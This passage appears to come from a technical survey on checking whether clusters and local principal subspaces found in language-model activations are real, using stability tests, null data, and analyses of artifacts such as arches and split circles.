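Noise alone produces sizeable angles in small clusters. The subspaces of two clusters of about 500 points near the bottom of the bowl would differ by about 31 degrees even if the clusters covered exactly the same region, as in the split-half check. Moving a cluster's centre 0.25 away from the bottom of the bowl, by contrast, tilts one direction of the tangent space by 27 degrees and leaves the other nine unchanged. In this example, ten moderate angles suggest noise, while one large angle suggests that the cluster has moved.

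On a continuous surface, different runs can put the cluster borders in quite different places, so many clusters may have no good match. The analyst can avoid matching by choosing a thousand activations and, for each one, comparing the subspaces of the clusters that contain it in each run. If these subspaces agree but cluster membership does not, the local directions are reliable even though the borders are not. The result can then be used to estimate tangent spaces, but not to claim that the regions are distinct concepts.

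### Prediction strength

Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, treat clustering as a prediction problem. Their method measures how well the clusters from one half of the data predict those in the other half:

1. Split the data into a training half and a test half.
2. Divide each half into K clusters.
3. Assign the test points to the nearest training centres.
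4. For each test cluster, compute the share of its pairs that the training centres also put together.
5. Take the lowest of these shares, and average it over several random splits.

Tibshirani and Walther choose the largest K whose prediction strength is above a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9. Prediction strength is always 1 for K = 1, so they choose K = 1 when no larger K passes the threshold, which indicates that the data have no reliable clusters.

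If the first run in the table above is the test clustering and the second gives the assignments by training centres, the three shares are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The prediction strength is 0.5, so three clusters would fail.

Tibshirani and Walther also applied the method to gene measurements from 85 breast cancer patients, in which an earlier study had described at least four classes. With hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups, the prediction strength was 0.53 for two clusters, 0.42 for three and 0.34 for four, so none of these divisions was reliable. However, they used a different version of the clustering algorithm and fewer genes than the original study, so this was not a direct test of its classes.

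The method uses the lowest share because an average hardly changes when K is slightly too large. If the data have 1,000 groups and K is 1,001, the algorithm may split one group unpredictably and recover the other 999 correctly, so the average stays near 99.9%. But with the lowest share, one unreliable cluster in a thousand is enough to fail the test. For activations, it is more useful to report how many clusters score above 0.8 and to interpret only those. Tibshirani and Walther also define a score for each point, which is the share of the other points in its cluster that the training centres group with it. Activations with low scores lie near unstable borders.

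A high prediction strength does not rule out a K that is too small. If clustering merges the same two groups in both halves of the data, each half predicts the other's clusters perfectly. Tibshirani and Walther acknowledge this limit and say their score measures variance but not bias.

### Consensus clustering

Instead of comparing two fits at a time, Monti, Tamayo and colleagues (2003), in *Consensus Clustering*, combine many fits into one table. They developed the method for gene expression data, and it works as follows:

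1. Draw many random subsamples and divide each into K clusters.
2. For every pair of points, count the subsamples that contain both.
3. Divide the number of times the pair fell into the same cluster by that count. The result is the pair's consensus rate.
4. Use the rates as similarities in a final clustering.

With 100 subsamples that each contain 80% of the points, a given pair appears together in about 64 of them. If the two points share a cluster in 48 of those, their consensus rate is 0.75. In a perfectly stable clustering, every rate would be 0 or 1. The average rate over pairs within a cluster measures that cluster's stability, and a point's average rate with a cluster's members measures how typical the point is of that cluster.

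Monti and colleagues illustrated the method on two artificial data sets in 600 dimensions, asking for three clusters and using 500 resamples. The table of rates showed three clear blocks for data from three Gaussian groups and none for uniform data.

The full table for a million activations would be too large to store conveniently, so the analyst can cluster large subsamples but record the rates only for a fixed set of 5,000 activations, which form about 12.5 million pairs. This set should come from many documents.

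### Why a wrong number of clusters can be stable

Analysts often choose the K that gives the most stable clusters, reasoning that too large a K forces the algorithm to split a real group at random and too small a K forces it to merge groups at random. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál showed in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* that this reasoning can fail for large samples.

The argument concerns algorithms that minimise an objective, such as the sum of squared errors in K-means. As the sample grows, the error of any set of centres approaches its error on the whole population. If a single solution is best for the population, large samples all lead to nearly the same clusters, and the result is stable. If several solutions are equally good because the data are symmetric, the algorithm's choice among them varies by chance, and the result is unstable. Neither outcome depends on whether K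 matches the number of groups.

A wrong K can be stable. When points are spread evenly over a line segment, K-means has a single best solution for every K, which cuts the segment into K equal pieces. Every K is therefore stable, although the data contain no groups.

Another of their examples has two equal groups, spread evenly from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. For K = 3, the algorithm must split one group. Centres at 2, 13 and 15 give the same error as centres at 1, 3 and 14, so the result is unstable. If the left group becomes slightly smaller, splitting the right group gives the lower error and K = 3 becomes stable, even though there are still only two groups.

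Sample size determines how quickly this happens. Suppose the left group has 49% of the population. By a rough calculation, a sample of 100 points favours the better solution only about 55% of the time, so two samples often disagree. A sample of 10,000 favours it about 90% of the time, and a sample of a million almost always does, so collecting more data makes the wrong K look more stable.

The running example shows the opposite problem, a useful K that is unstable. Rotating the bowl's first ten axes among themselves leaves the surface unchanged, so rotating any optimal clustering gives another equally good one. K-means is therefore unstable for every K above 1, however many points the analyst collects. Yet about 450 clusters would give reasonable estimates of the tangent space at the bottom of the bowl.

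Ben-David, Pál and Simon later settled the main question this work had left open. In *Stability of k-Means Clustering*, they showed that the stability of K-means depends only on the number of best solutions.

Von Luxburg's overview gives two replies. The first is that the theory describes an ideal algorithm that always finds the best solution, while real K-means often stops at a worse one that depends on its starting centres. In the example with two groups, if two of the three starting centres fall in the left group, they usually stay there and split it. Real K-means can therefore switch between the two solutions from run to run even when one is better, and this instability shows that K is too large.

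Von Luxburg calls this switching "jumping" and distinguishes it from "jittering", the small shifts of cluster borders from one sample to the next. She expects jumping to matter more in practice. Refitting with new seeds on the same data measures jumping, while refitting on new documents from the same starting centres mainly measures jittering. But the evidence for the reply is limited, because the proof covers only two well-separated Gaussian groups on a line, where K = 2 is stable and K = 3 is not. When K is too small, the result can be stable or unstable depending on small details of the data.

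The second reply is that even if every K eventually becomes stable, some do so faster than others. The instability multiplied by √n settles at a value that depends on K and tends to be higher when cluster borders pass through dense regions. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved that the share of points close to the borders limits how unstable a clustering can be. But they also found stable clusterings whose borders run through dense regions, so stability does not prove there is a gap between clusters.

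Von Luxburg cautiously supports using stability to choose K, but only when the data has roughly ten groups, not a hundred, and the values of K being considered are similarly small. Analyses of activations often use hundreds or thousands of clusters, and there is little basis for choosing K by stability at that scale. The refits are still useful for finding which individual regions and subspaces reappear.

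### How stability scores behave without structure

Stability scores can also change with K when the data have no groups. Von Luxburg shows that instability rises with K on points spread evenly over a square, which favours small K. Consensus clustering can have the opposite bias. In *M3C*, John, Watson and colleagues (2020) simulated a single Gaussian cluster and measured consensus by the share of pairs with intermediate consensus rates. Consensus appeared to improve steadily up to K = 10, the largest value they tried. As K grows, more pairs are apart in nearly every run, so this share can fall even if the clusters are meaningless.

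In 2014, Şenbabaoğlu and colleagues showed that consensus clustering reports clusters in data that have none, and recommended comparing the result with artificial data that have the same correlations as the real data. John and colleagues later turned this comparison into a formal test and applied it to seven published medical data sets. They found no significant evidence of clusters in two of them, one on lupus and one on breast cancer (lowest p-values 0.15 and 0.27), although the original studies had each reported seven subtypes. These results show that data from a single Gaussian could look about as stable as these two data sets, but they do not prove that the subtypes are unreal.

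For activations, a similar test has four steps:

1. Choose one measure in advance, such as the average adjusted Rand index between seeds or the reconstruction error on new documents.
2. Generate 99 null data sets with as many points and coordinates as the real data.
3. Apply exactly the same preprocessing, settings and number of restarts to each.
4. Count the null data sets that score at least as well as the real data, add 1, and divide by 100. This is the p-value.

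With 99 null data sets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. If fitting takes a lot of compute, 19 data sets are enough to reach 0.05. John and colleagues obtain smaller values by fitting a smooth curve to the simulated scores, and report a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰ for artificial data with four clusters. That value depends on the shape of the curve far beyond any simulated score, so it is safer to read it only as very small. Testing many values of K also increases the chance that at least one looks significant, so the p-values need correcting for multiple testing.

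### Three kinds of null data for activations

The simplest null data come from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the activations. To sample from it, the analyst runs a global PCA on the activations and draws an independent, zero-mean normal value for each component, with that component's variance. The analyst then multiplies each component direction by its value, adds up the results and adds the mean to get one artificial activation. These data have the same global directions as the real data but no groups and no curvature.

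Gaussian null data also help test whether local subspaces are better than global ones. Repeating Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison of the two on such data would show how much of the local model's advantage comes just from having more directions to choose from.

The second kind of null data is made by shuffling the real values of each PCA component separately among the activations. This keeps the covariance almost unchanged and preserves the distribution along each component, including heavy tails and extreme values, but removes the remaining dependence between components. Von Luxburg describes shuffling the original coordinates as a practical way to make null data. With activations, that would also destroy the correlations between coordinates, so the real data could score better than the null data for that reason alone.

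Shuffling can preserve real groups. If two groups differ along a single component, that component's values still have two peaks after shuffling, so the null data also have two groups. If the activations don't beat the null data, they may still have groups, but the distributions along separate components could explain the result.

The third kind is a continuous curved surface with noise. The analyst draws points from a d-dimensional ball, adds curved directions computed from the squares and products of their coordinates, scales the result to roughly match the variances of the activations, and adds noise. The bowl in the running example is a simple case. Because the true dimension and curvature are uncertain, it is best to try several plausible values of each.

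| Null data | What they keep | What they remove | Claim in doubt if they score as well as the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | Mean and covariance | Groups, curvature and unusual tails | The activations have structure beyond their global covariance |
| Shuffled PCA values | Covariance and the distribution along each component | Other dependence between components | The structure involves several components jointly |
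| Curved surface | Approximate variances, with a chosen dimension and curvature | Gaps between regions | The regions are separate groups |

K-means can leave a lower error on the real data than on Gaussian data even when the real data has no groups. With 1,000 clusters, it would leave a squared error of about 1.94 per point on a Gaussian with the same covariance as the bowl in the running example. On the bowl, the error would be below 1.9, because the points lie on a surface and have no long tails. With a million points, chance variation is far smaller than this difference, so the test would reject the Gaussian even though the bowl has no groups. Only the comparison with a curved surface would show that the lower error doesn't come from groups.

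### Checking labels and practical uses

Descriptions of regions need their own comparison, because people and language models readily find themes in short lists of text. Shafran and colleagues had a language model label each direction in a region from the 12 passages with the highest values along it and, separately, the 12 with the lowest. The model and the human annotators could answer that there was no pattern, but rarely did. Either the directions are meaningful or the annotators were too willing to see a pattern. Mixing in sets of 12 passages drawn at random from the same region could help show which. If the annotators find patterns in these about as often, the labels are evidence about the region's theme but not about its directions.

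Clusters can also succeed at a practical task without the divisions between them being correct. Tuononen and colleagues tested whether their clusters in the radio receiver could identify unfamiliar inputs, which should fall outside every cluster. The original method wrongly put 15.6% of the unfamiliar inputs into clusters, while the improved version did this with only two inputs but left out 21% of the ordinary test data, compared with about 8% for the original. A single cluster around all the familiar data could pass the same test, so the result supports the outer boundary of the data more than any division inside it.

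## How wrong settings create false structure or hide real structure

Refitting and null data can show that a result is unreliable, but not which setting is responsible. The analyst also needs to know whether that setting is too high or too low, because changing the cluster number or neighbourhood size in the wrong direction makes the problem worse. Most wrong settings show up in the eigenvalues, the cluster borders or the neighbour lists, and each can be tested for separately.

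### A circle cut into arcs

Too many clusters can divide one continuous shape into pieces that look like separate types. Suppose points lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 and the analyst divides it into K equal arcs. Let a = π/K be half the angle of one arc. PCA on the arc gives one direction along it and one across it, with variances

along = 1/2 − sin(2a)/(4a)

across = 1/2 + sin(2a)/(4a) − (sin(a)/a)²

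The last term is the squared distance between the arc's mean and the centre of the circle.

| Arcs K | Variance along | Variance across | Across as a share of along | Dimensions by the 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 100% | 2 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.095 | 19% | 2 |
| 3 | 0.293 | 0.023 | 7.8% | 2 |
| 4 | 0.182 | 0.0077 | 4.3% | 1 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 0.0005 | 1.0% | 1 |

The dimension estimated by the 5% rule, which counts eigenvalues above 5% of the largest, drops from two to one at K = 4. Both estimates are defensible, since a circle is locally one-dimensional but needs a plane to contain it. However, describing the data as four nearly straight segments leaves out the loop. Because nearby points on the circle are alike, each segment also has coherent examples, so the analyst can easily name the segments separately.

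To recover the loop, the analyst has to rejoin the pieces, for example by linking two clusters whenever some activations lie about equally far from both centres and farther from all the others. On the circle with K = 4, every cluster has two links, and following them leads back to the start. On a line cut into four, the two end pieces have only one link each. A filled disc cut into quarters also gives a ring of links, but unlike the circle, it contains points about equally far from all four centres. With noisy activations, it is best to measure these distances in the subspace that contains the centres.

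A histogram is a less reliable test. Suppose the analyst projects the points of two adjacent quarter-circles onto the line through the two centres. The values run from −1 to 1, but only 6% fall in the middle tenth of that range, while 29% fall in the two outer twentieths combined. The histogram therefore has two peaks and a valley, although the points are evenly spaced along the arc. Two separate groups would leave the middle nearly empty.

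*Beyond Explained Variance* (Marchetti, 2026) describes a real case of this kind, using nine measurements of each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal, *Kuehneotherium*. A PCA scatter plot of the data, published by Jolliffe and Cadima in 2016, seemed to show clusters in one half. Marchetti reanalysed the data with t-SNE, which draws a map designed to keep near neighbours together, and with persistent homology, which links points within a growing distance of each other and records which loops last. Both methods indicated a one-dimensional ring without clear clusters.

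Marchetti also compared the cosine distances between pairs of teeth with those between random points on a circle. On a circle, distances near the two extremes are the most common, for the same reason as the projected values above, and the teeth showed a similar U shape. That agreement is only qualitative, and two tight groups on opposite sides would also produce a U shape. With 88 points, a ring is also likely to have some gaps by chance. The case for a ring therefore depends mostly on the persistent homology.

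### Regions that share a theme

The true shape of a language model's activations isn't known, but the themes of neighbouring regions give a rough indication of whether clustering has split a structure. Shafran and colleagues used mixtures with K = 8,000 and compared the themes of 670 regions with those of their three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour shared the region's theme in 61% of cases, at least two did in 36%, and all three did in 20%. These figures add up to an average of 1.17 same-theme neighbours per region, or 39% of all the pairs compared.

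They also linked each region to its nearest neighbours and followed the links outwards. One group of regions found this way covered emotions, with separate regions for happiness and surprise. This resembles joining the arcs of the circle, except that every region, even an isolated one, gets the same number of neighbours, however far away they are. A link is therefore weaker evidence than a border with activations on it.

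The 61% could come from a continuum that the mixture cut up, or from distinct but related concepts. The language model that judged the themes was told to be conservative, but also to count a neighbour whose theme was clearly related "even if a bit different". Happiness and surprise would therefore count as related under either explanation. Repeating the judgement with three randomly chosen regions would show how much of the 61% comes from proximity, but the analyst would still have to look at the borders between regions to distinguish a cut continuum from related concepts.

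### Merged groups

Too few clusters have the opposite effect, since one cluster then covers two or more groups. Suppose a share p of its points comes from a group with mean m₁ and covariance C₁, and the rest from a group with mean m₂ and covariance C₂. The mean of the merged cluster is pm₁ + (1 − p)m₂. The first group's mean therefore differs from it by (1 − p)(m₁ − m₂), and the second group's by −p(m₁ − m₂). Weighting the squares of these differences by p and 1 − p and adding them gives a factor of p(1 − p), so the covariance of the merged cluster is

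C = pC₁ + (1 − p)C₂ + p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₂)(m₁ − m₂)ᵀ

The last term adds one direction, from one mean to the other. The variance it adds along that direction is p(1 − p) times the squared distance between the means. The other two terms contribute each group's own directions, so two groups with ten directions each can produce a cluster with as many as 21.

Merging two groups into one cluster can make the cluster appear to have far fewer dimensions than either group. In one example, the groups are equal in size and each is as wide as the neighbourhood of radius 0.5 in the running example, with a variance of 0.0208 in each of ten directions. Their centres are 1 apart, in a direction perpendicular to both subspaces, and there is no noise. The merged cluster then has a variance of 0.25 along the line between the centres. If both groups have the same ten directions, the variance in each stays at 0.0208,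 and the 5% rule gives 11 dimensions. If the two subspaces are perpendicular to each other, the cluster has twenty directions with a variance of 0.0104 each. All twenty fall below the rule's cutoff of 0.0125, so the rule gives one dimension.

When the groups' subspaces differ by an angle between 0 and 90 degrees, PCA also returns directions that belong to neither group. Suppose each group has one direction with variance v, and the two directions are at an angle φ. In an equal mixture, the eigenvalues from these directions are v(1 + cos φ)/2 and v(1 − cos φ)/2. At 60 degrees they are three-quarters and one-quarter of v, and the larger one corresponds to the direction halfway between the groups, 30 degrees from each true direction.

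To test whether a cluster merges two groups, the analyst can split it in two and remeasure the variance along its original leading direction within each half. If the cluster is continuous, much of that variance remains (19% for a half-circle, 25% for an evenly filled line and 36% for a Gaussian). For the two groups above, with the running example's noise added, only about 0.2% would remain. The analyst should also compare the other directions between the halves, because large principal angles between them mean that the merged subspace mixed two different ones.

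A small group near a much larger one is easy to miss. If 1% of the points lie at a distance of 1 from the rest, their separation adds a variance of only 0.0099, about half that of a tangent direction in the example. At a distance of 5, it adds 0.25, and the direction between the groups becomes the leading one. Counting the activations with extreme values along a strong direction can show whether it comes from only a few of them.

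### Directions that come from noise

If the neighbourhood is too small, PCA still returns R mutually perpendicular directions in order of variance, but many of them mostly reflect noise. Kaslovsky and Meyer treat a small gap between the eigenvalues as a warning that the estimated subspace contains a direction perpendicular to the surface. Either noise or curvature can cause this. A large enough new sample at the same radius helps to tell which, because only a direction caused by curvature appears again.

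Annotators can easily mistake a noise direction for a meaningful one because they usually read the examples with the highest values along it, and those examples can share the region's theme even when the direction is noise. In the 105-point neighbourhood of the running example, the fitted points have a variance of about 0.030 along each leading direction, but new points from the same region have only about 0.006. Most of the spread among the fitted points therefore comes from the directions aligning by chance with those points' noise. To check a label, annotators should propose it from one set of documents and test whether it predicts the ranking of activations from another set.

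In Shafran and colleagues' study, people classified directions as semantic or syntactic from such passages. Their average agreement on 58 directions was 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both labels were equally common, that would mean agreeing about 65% of the time. The language model agreed somewhat better with the people, at 0.44. Some directions may mix the two, so the low agreement doesn't prove that they are noise, but it leaves little support for detailed claims about any one of them.

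Single directions can be arbitrary even when the subspace is accurate. *The curse of isotropy* (2023) explains that when several directions have the same true variance, the individual principal components remain unstable however much data is used, because any rotation of them within the subspace fits equally well. Each component can then be an arbitrary mixture of more meaningful factors, so the paper recommends interpreting the whole subspace. It also suggests treating close eigenvalues as equal, especially in small samples. By a common rule of thumb, an eigenvalue estimated from k points has a relative error of about √(2/k), or 4.5% for 977 points. In the running example, all ten tangent directions have equal variance, so their order in the output is arbitrary.

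Factor analysis doesn't fix the rotation either, so Shafran and colleagues take the same view in a separate test. They placed an activation in its region's ten-dimensional subspace and compared the ten nearest activations there with the ten farthest. Annotators counted the position as meaningful if the nearest ones shared with the activation a concept that was weak or absent among the farthest. Across 50 activations per method, the interpretable parts of an activation made up 96% of the summed length of all its parts, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders.

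That score covers the region centres as well as the local positions. If a centre has a much larger norm than the offset from it, the score can be high even when the offset is uninformative. A random ten-dimensional subspace would also keep some similar activations close together. Running the same test on random subspaces would show how much the fitted directions contribute.

### Repeated text and repeated tokens

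A neighbourhood can contain enough activations but little variety. A causal language model computes each activation from the current token and the ones before it, so if many documents open with the same licence notice, their activations are identical at each token of the notice. If the notice comes later, after different text, they are often nearly identical. The nearest neighbours of an activation in such a passage may all be copies, and local PCA then describes only the small differences caused by the earlier text.

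A few copies of one point can also distort an otherwise good neighbourhood. In the running example, suppose 20 of the 977 points within a radius of 0.5 are copies of a point near the edge. The copies share the same noise, so averaging them doesn't reduce it. Their squared distance from the neighbourhood's mean is about 1.9, of which 1.64 is noise. By the formula for merged groups, they add a direction with a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 × 1.9, or about 0.037. The tangent eigenvalues are only about 0.023, so the leading direction now points mostly along that one point's noise.

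Split-half checks miss a false direction produced by near-identical contexts if copies fall in both halves, which can happen even when each document stays in one half. A better check is to count the different documents and contexts in each neighbourhood, keep one activation from each set of near-identical contexts, and rerun local PCA. If the leading direction disappears, the copies produced it.

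A neighbourhood can also consist of one token in many different contexts. In Gemma-2-2B, Shafran and colleagues found a region around the word "developing", with different directions for developing symptoms, developing countries and drug development. This is a real pattern in the activations, but it reflects the uses of one word rather than a general concept of development. To check which of these a region represents, the analyst can exclude activations on the same token and search for neighbours again. If the theme remains, it comes from the context as well as the word.

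### The arch effect

When neighbourhoods are too large, curvature in the data shows up as extra directions, which an analyst may mistake for separate features. The best-known example is the arch effect. If points lie along a continuum, at positions t from 0 to 1, and the similarity of two points depends only on the distance between them, then the first two principal components are approximately cosine waves. The first follows cos(πt), which falls steadily from one end to the other, and the second follows cos(2πt), which is high at both ends and low in the middle.

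The second component is a function of the first, because cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, so plotting one against the other gives a parabola. The two are uncorrelated, so they look like independent features. The analyst might label the first "short to long" and the second "extreme to typical", although the data vary in only one way.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained to predict the properties of atomic nuclei, discusses a related problem that Shinn called "phantom oscillations" in 2023. These are wave-shaped components that PCA produces from data that contain no oscillation. Noise, smooth variation over time or space, and small shifts between observations can cause them. Each component typically has a different frequency, and those with the lowest frequencies explain the most variance.

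According to the paper, its components differ from those that smoothness alone would produce, because the representations of proton numbers show both an even-odd split and periodic patterns. The split is the stronger evidence because it alternates at every step, which is the highest possible frequency, and smoothness alone would put such a pattern among the weakest components.

A simple test for an arch is to predict each later component from the squares and products of the earlier ones, using new points. In the running example at a radius of 0.6, the squares of the ten tangent coordinates would explain about 85% of the variance along the eleventh direction, and noise would account for the rest. If the eleventh direction were an independent feature, the squares would explain almost none of its variance. The multiscale procedure described earlier is another option if the smaller neighbourhoods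 still hold enough points.

### The character-count curve

A curved shape can also play a role in the network's computation, as the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows. Gurnee and colleagues first found ten dictionary features for a token's position in a line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and two are usually active at once. The features are closer to markers along a single curve, although they look like ten types of line position when read separately. Combining the two or three active features at each count reproduces the average activations for all 150 counts quite closely, with slight kinks near the markers.

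The list of ten features is correct but more complicated than necessary, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". In their appendix, they report similar features in dictionaries of different sizes, with some splitting further by line width. Using more pieces therefore doesn't guarantee a clearer description.

A linear probe, which predicts the count from a weighted sum of coordinates, can also make the curve look like a straight line. After layer 1, the probe reaches an R² of 0.985. A spring-shaped curve gives the same result, because height along the spring's axis can predict position almost perfectly even though the curve also turns in other directions. Gurnee and colleagues started with probes for a single direction and made little progress until they found the dictionary features.

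A third possible mistake is to read the ripples in the curve as a repeating pattern in the counts. As two counts get farther apart, their average activations go from similar to partly opposite and then back to similar. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced these ripples in a model that had no repeating pattern. They took vectors around a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, and projected them from 150 dimensions to the five with the largest eigenvalues. The ripples appeared because five dimensions can't hold so many nearly perpendicular vectors. Two distant counts can therefore have similar activations without the network treating them alike.

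The ripples are still part of the network's own geometry, because the network packs the counts into few dimensions. It also uses the bends. Some attention heads, the parts of the network that compare token positions, rotate the character-count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. Before this rotation, the directions for counts and line widths have a cosine of at most about 0.25, and afterwards the best-matching ones are almost parallel. This rotation would be impossible if the counts lay along a single direction. An analyst who removed every curved component as an arch artifact would therefore remove something the network needs to detect the end of a line.

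### Clusters as combinations of concepts

A more general objection is that clusters capture combinations of concepts rather than single ones. One cluster might combine happiness with sunshine, and another happiness with food. Both would separate happy passages from sad ones, but neither would contain every happy passage.

We should expect clustering to do this if a network adds its concepts together. Suppose each activation is the sum of one of five topic vectors and one of two emotion vectors, happy and sad, plus a little noise. The activations then form ten groups, one for each combination. With K = 10, K-means can find all ten, but happiness is split across five of them. If the topics are farther apart than the emotions, K = 5 gives one region per topic. Each region then merges a happy group and a sad group, so by the formula above, emotion appears as a direction in each region's local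 subspace.

This is also the best reply to the objection, because the concept is still there in both cases, though no single region contains all of it. The analyst can test for it. If the representations of emotion and topic add together, the difference between the happy and sad centres should be the same vector for every topic, and with K = 5, the emotion directions in the five regions should be parallel. If the differences point in unrelated directions, the network may represent happiness differently in different contexts. But the analyst has to know which regions to pair, which is hard with thousands of unlabelled clusters.

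Rumbelow, who developed a clustering method called exemplar partitioning, argues that a network may really have learned two representations of happiness, and that merging them would only make the result look better to people. She notes that no one has a ground truth for models of a reasonable size, so an accurate description of an odd representation can look like a failed method. Without causal tests, though, someone could defend almost any odd cluster this way. Rumbelow argues that good tests are usually causal, and she calls her own experiments inconclusive.

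### What interventions can settle

Interventions on activations can show whether the network uses the information in a subspace. Gurnee and colleagues took the average activations for each character count and removed their leading directions from an early layer. Predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break, and removing random subspaces of the same size had little effect. In a second test, at the end of a prompt that was 42 characters into its line, they subtracted the average activation for that count and added the average for another. Making this change within six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

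These tests are good evidence that the subspace carries the count, but they don't show that it carries nothing else. Gurnee and colleagues warn that other features may share the same directions, though they consider this less likely here because the subspace is active most of the time. Comparing against a random subspace is also an easy test, since a random subspace usually holds little variance. Removing another subspace with the same variance would be a stricter test.

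Interventions provide less evidence about cluster borders. Whether an analyst cuts the circle into 4 arcs or 40, moving an activation to the centre of any arc will tend to produce the output typical of that part of the circle, so successful steering doesn't show that the cluster is a natural unit. Moving an activation gradually from one region to the next is more informative, but the path should follow the data. The straight line between the centres of adjacent quarter-circles passes 0.64 of a radius from the middle of the circle, where there are no data points and the network may respond unpredictably.

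Even on the right path, a sudden change in the output doesn't prove that the representation has separate states. The word "aluminum" either fits on the line or doesn't, so the prediction can switch abruptly while the count changes smoothly. Measuring several outputs with different thresholds helps, because a continuous variable should make them switch at different points.

An intervention can also fail for reasons other than a poor choice of K or rank. On 100 regions in Gemma-2-2B, Shafran and colleagues got an average steering score of 0.24 by moving activations towards a region's centre, but only 0.12 by adding the centre as a direction. The regions were the same, so the difference came from the type of intervention. The layer also matters. In their multiple-choice test on Gemma, the mixture's accuracy rose from 36% at layer 16 to 80% at layer 17, and ordinary PCA's rose almost as much,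 from 37% to 78%. A poor result at layer 16 would therefore be weak evidence against the chosen K or rank.
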